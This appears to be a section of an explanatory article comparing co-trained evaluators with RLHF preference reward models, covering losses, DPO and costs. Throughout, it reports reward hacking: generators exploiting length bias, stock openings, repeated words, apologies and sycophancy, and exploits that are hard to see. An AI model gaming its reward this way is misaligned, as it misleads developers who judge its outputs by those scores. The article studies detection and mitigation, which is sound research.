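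Co-training also does not prevent some exploits. If the references contain a flaw, output that copies it will look genuine to the evaluator. If the evaluator cannot detect an error, such as a subtle bug in a long program, more training examples may not help. Wiliński and colleagues limit their claim to the length shortcut they observed and say it does not guarantee against other kinds of reward hacking.

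Developers can watch for exploitation during training by comparing the generator's scores with those of reference texts that the evaluator has not trained on. A generator that matches the references should score about the same as they do. If its texts consistently score higher, as they did under the frozen evaluator that favoured length, the generator has learned to produce something that the evaluator scores too highly. This check takes little computation, but it misses any exploit that leaves the generator's scores at or below those of the references.

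## How does it differ from learning a reward from human preferences?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the generator trains on the reward model's scores. Training against a learned evaluator can use the same kind of network, the same loss and the same policy gradient, but differs mainly in what the training labels mean.

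### From comparisons to scores

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarise Reddit posts this way. Labellers read a post and two summaries and chose the better summary. For a post $x$, the reward model $r$ gives each summary a number, and its loss on one comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, Y_{\text{better}}) - r(x, Y_{\text{worse}})\big)$$

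where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the share of people who prefer one text to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

If 73 of 100 readers prefer summary A to summary B, the loss is lowest when A scores $\log(73/27) = 0.99$ higher. If B also scores 0.99 higher than a third summary, C, the model predicts that 88% of readers would prefer A to C, although nobody has compared them. Scoring all texts on one scale makes it possible to learn from scattered comparisons, but it also averages the preferences of readers whose tastes conflict.

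Stiennon and colleagues started with a generator trained by maximum likelihood on human-written summaries. They then used PPO to raise its score minus a KL penalty weighted by $\beta$.

### The same loss with a different label

GAD, the distillation method described earlier, trains its evaluator with the same paired loss. The only change is that the teacher's response is always treated as the better text and the generator's response as the worse one, whatever their quality.

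Under this loss, the ideal evaluator's score is $\log(\tau/\pi)$ plus a constant set by the prompt, where $\tau$ is the response's probability among the references and $\pi$ is its probability under the generator. With source labels, the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt therefore depends on how likely each response is among the references and under the generator, whereas with preference labels it depends only on what readers think of the two responses.

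Suppose the reference writers open 80% of their answers with a greeting, the generator does so half the time, and 73% of readers prefer an answer without one.

| | Source label | Preference label |
|---|---|---|
| What the label records | Which text is a reference | Which text a reader prefers |
| Score gap at the start (greeting minus no greeting) | +1.39 | −0.99 |
| Score gap once 80% of generated answers have a greeting | 0 | −0.99 |
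| Generated answers with a greeting after training | 80% | 12% if $\beta = 0.5$, 0.005% if $\beta = 0.1$ |

The source column assumes an ideal evaluator that keeps learning and no KL penalty. Its reward favours the greeting, which most readers dislike, and penalises the answers they would prefer. In the preference column, greetings become rarer, as most readers want, but too rare. With a weak KL penalty the generator almost never writes one, although more than a quarter of readers like them.

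### How much a habit reveals about the source

The greeting is an example of what Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, call a spurious feature. They studied a cheap way of making preference data in which one large model and one small model answer every prompt and the large model's answer always counts as the better one. That is a source label in the place of a preference. If the large model's answers have some feature with probability $p_1$ and the small model's with probability $p_2$, a classifier that looks only at this feature picks out the "better" answer with accuracy

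$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_1 - p_2 \rvert$$

If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, bullet points alone are enough to identify the source of an answer with 75% accuracy. Collecting more answers from the same two models does not lower this figure. The average can also hide larger gaps within particular subjects. If one model uses bullet points more often than the other in maths answers but less often in code answers, the overall rates may be the same, even though bullet points still help identify the source within each subject.

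Curci and colleagues trained models on such pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO applies the preference loss to the generator itself, using $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ as the score, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, so it needs no separate reward model. For a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, data from many models ranked by a language-model judge raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 percentage points. Data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average, although the larger model in each pair generally wrote better answers. The two datasets differ in the variety of their texts and in their labels. Adding more models without a judge recovered part of the gain for most of the generators tested, so the labels explain only some of the gap.

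A co-trained evaluator has a partial defence that these fixed pairs lack. Once the generator uses bullet points as often as the references do, $p_1$ equals $p_2$ and the feature is no longer rewarded. In DPO the pairs never change, so the loss keeps favouring bullet points even after the generator has adopted them. Wiliński and colleagues tried both methods on references and the generator's own responses. Starting from their fine-tuned Qwen model, DPO reached a win rate of 82.0% against the original model, and the co-trained evaluator reached 85.8%. Without fine-tuning first, the win rates were 46.9% and 72.1%. Only the second gap exceeds the margin of error. The evaluator also had an advantage unrelated to co-training, because its inputs included another model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness.

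### Where training comes to rest

When the generator matches the references, an ideal evaluator scores every text the same and learning stops. Wiliński and colleagues note that the signal weakens by design as the generator approaches this point, which their generators did not reach. A perfect match would give a reference a 50% chance of outscoring a generated response. Without prior fine-tuning, that chance fell from 83% to 68% for the Qwen model and stayed near 80% for a Gemma model.

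A preference reward has no such stopping point, so the generator can surpass its examples. A text that readers prefer keeps its higher score however often the generator writes it, and only the KL penalty or the end of training limits how far the generator shifts toward such texts. In Stiennon and colleagues' tests, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on preferences to the human-written references 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the references, the figure was 43%. For a preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters, it was still about 65% after a correction for its longer summaries. Training an evaluator on those references would not have taught it to reward this improvement, and it might have penalised it, since few of the references were that good.

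The lack of a stopping point also makes exploitation harder to notice. Generated texts that consistently outscore the references are a warning sign with a learned evaluator but the goal with a preference model. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their reward so that the references averaged zero, and they intended good summaries to score higher. A high score could therefore mean either a better summary or a mistake by the reward model, and distinguishing the two requires a judgement from outside the training loop.

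### Over-optimisation from 2020 to 2026

Stiennon and colleagues ran this check on an early version of their reward model by training generators with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers liked the summaries less while the predicted preference kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

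Human labels are too expensive for mapping this effect in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model. It labelled the comparisons, smaller proxy models learned from those labels, and generators trained on the proxies. The gold model could then score any number of texts. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

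$$d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each proxy. The curve rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy's own score continues to climb. The gold model is itself a learned model, so the study measured how a copy diverges from its original, not how either diverges from people.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps on two tasks, replying to counselling patients and writing short stories. Both reward models had learned from human preferences, those of clinical psychologists for the counselling replies and those of readers for the stories. The reward rose throughout training, but scores on separate benchmarks peaked and then fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began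 with "Okay", and almost every story contained "galactic", whatever the prompt.

Those two habits are easy to detect by comparing the generator's output with ordinary text. A co-trained evaluator with human stories as references would soon learn that "galactic" is a sign of a generated story. The preference model lacks this information because its training data consists of judgements about individual pairs, which don't show how often the generator repeats itself.

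Their remedy, Dynalize, adds something similar. Every five steps, a separate language model reads 32 of the generator's texts with their scores and may write one new penalty for a habit that the reward seems to encourage. A judge checks every text against the active penalties, and each penalty that applies lowers that text's reward by 0.5.

| Task and training | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score |
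|---|---|---|
| Counselling, preference reward only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, preference reward only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peak and reduced the later decline, but both scores still ended below their best. A habit also has to spread before the language model can detect it. The share of replies starting with "Okay" grew just as fast under Dynalize until a penalty explicitly covered that opening.

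### Refreshing the reward model

A preference model is harder to update during training than an adversarial evaluator, because people have to compare the new texts. The adversarial evaluator's labels record only whether the generator wrote each text, so a program can assign them correctly without human labelling. Stiennon and colleagues updated their preference model in rounds, sending large batches of comparisons to labellers and retraining on everything collected so far.

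Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to manage without new labels. They retrain the reward model on the old comparisons but give more weight to texts that the current generator is likely to write. The weight of a comparison between $a$ and $b$ is

$$w = \frac{\pi(a)\,\pi(b)}{\pi_0(a)\,\pi_0(b)}$$

The reward model has limited capacity, so this concentrates its accuracy on the kind of text the generator now produces. For summaries by a 1-billion-parameter model, the average win rate against the reference summaries over three runs rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%, according to a gold reward model.

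It is less clear that the reweighting caused the gain. To limit noise, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 1,000 into 1.007. They also moved the KL penalty's reference point to the latest generator at each stage. In a single-run comparison, moving the reference point while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. Retraining the reward model once gave 68.6%, and twice gave 71.7%. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from letting the generator move further from its starting point.

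Other designs use other sources of new information. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the generator's internal states into the reward model so that the scores can adapt as those states change. In its case study, a reward model had learned to favour apologies, and the generator apologised until training collapsed. *CoRe* (2026), which concerns video, continually refits its reward model on the generator's current samples, with a three-way version of the Bradley-Terry loss intended to ensure that the scores still measure quality.

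Retraining the reward model does not always prevent exploitation. Baldo and colleagues retrained theirs on the habits that Dynalize had found, but the generator still ended up exploiting it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also warns that a generator and an evaluator that adapt to each other can settle on a form of exploitation that is harder to see.

### Data and computing costs

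Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, argue that preference data is popular because choosing the better of two answers is easier than writing a good one. Even so, the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected took thousands of hours to label. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by 1.8.

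Preference labels are also noisy. Stiennon and colleagues' carefully trained labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. A source label always identifies the source correctly, but it isn't a reliable measure of quality.

Which method is cheaper depends on what the developer already has. If they have thousands of good texts, or a stronger model that can write them, source labels cost almost nothing. If people would have to write each reference from scratch, comparisons are usually cheaper. A language model can also replace the human labellers, but it adds its own biases.

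Wang and colleagues point out that RLHF with PPO keeps four models in memory: the generator, a fixed copy of its starting version, the reward model and the value network. GRPO removes the value network with either kind of reward. A frozen preference model only has to score texts, whereas a co-trained evaluator also needs memory and time for its own updates. Even with a frozen reward model, reinforcement learning took a lot of compute, about 320 GPU-days for Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter generator.

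### Bias in the judgements

A weakness of preference labels is that they record a choice but not the reason for it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted an interpretable reward model to choices that a language model made while following written principles. The principles discouraged sycophancy, but the fitted reward gave it a positive weight.

Length is the best-documented bias. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias can push the generator towards another, because features such as length, confidence and agreement with the user tend to occur together. Source labels can also favour length, as they did in Wiliński and colleagues' frozen evaluator, where the bias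 reflected a difference between two sets of texts. In preference data, the bias can reflect what people chose, in which case more data of the same kind will not remove it.

A preference model can learn to recognise which language model wrote a text. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that current reward models are sensitive to the writing styles of particular language models. It warns that a generator may receive inflated scores when it shares a base model with its reward model.

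### Credit for single tokens

Neither kind of label shows which words led to the score. Stiennon and colleagues gave the reward only at the end of each summary and relied on PPO's value network to estimate each token's contribution. Sun and van der Schaar describe a method that divides a preference score among the tokens according to how much attention the reward model gave each one. This takes little computation, but it gives only a rough estimate of each token's importance because it doesn't measure what would have happened with a different token.

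Rollouts work equally well with both rewards, because they only need a score for each finished text. The practical advantage of source labels is that a program can label partial texts automatically, as in ScratchGAN's training, because every prefix of a reference text is itself reference text. A preference between two whole answers doesn't tell us which first half is better, since the preferred answer may have the worse beginning. But as explained earlier, a prefix's score is not the expected score of the finished text, so the extra labels do not solve the credit assignment problem.

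### Combining the two

Several methods mix the two kinds of label. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) describes one of the simplest, SPIN. It pairs each reference with a text from the generator and treats the reference as preferred in DPO-style training. This turns existing examples into preference data without human labelling, but the labels still show only which text is the reference and which is generated.

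POLAR, introduced in July 2025, trains its reward model on source labels and then on human preferences. In pre-training, the model learns to tell the outputs of different policies apart. This requires no human judgement, so the training set can be very large. The model then learns from human preferences which of those differences matter. In the greeting example, it would learn to notice greetings in the first stage and learn that most readers dislike them in the second. Splitting the training this way makes sense if recognising differences takes far more data than learning which ones people care about.

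RLAC, from November 2025, keeps the adversarial game but changes the evaluator's task. Its critic looks for a specific fault in the generator's text, such as a false statement or an input that makes a program fail, and an outside validator checks whether the fault is real. The critic is rewarded if it is, and otherwise the generator is. An unusual but correct answer is therefore not penalized, whereas an evaluator trained on source labels might reject it. Training can also continue after the generator surpasses any reference, as long as the critic still finds real faults. However, someone has to supply the validator, and faults it cannot check, such as a dull plot, do not affect the reward.

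### Which method suits which task

A learned evaluator suits tasks where good examples exist and the aim is to resemble them, such as copying a teacher model's answers or keeping a programmer's style. Learning from human preferences is a better fit when people can recognise quality more easily than they can produce it, or when the available examples are mediocre. With either method, something other than the reward model has to be used to check the results. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends fresh human judgements and adversarial prompts.

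There is little evidence for choosing between them on the same task. The closest comparison is by Wiliński and colleagues, who tested their evaluator against a reward that averages the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings among the evaluator's inputs. The table gives win rates against each generator's original version.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the references | 79.0% | 50.1% |
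| Fine-tuning, then the average rating as reward | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then the co-trained evaluator | 85.8% | 61.8% |

The evaluator won clearly with the Qwen model but lost clearly with the Gemma model. One possible reason is that fine-tuning had helped Qwen a great deal and Gemma hardly at all, so resembling the references may have been a better goal for Qwen. However, the ratings came from prompting a language model, not from a reward model trained on comparisons.

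Stiennon and colleagues wanted a fairer test of preferences against examples, in which labellers would put as much effort into writing high-quality summaries for likelihood training as into comparing summaries, but they could not afford to collect the written ones. None of the later studies described here has one group of annotators spend half of a fixed number of hours writing references and half comparing outputs, then trains the same generator on each set of data.
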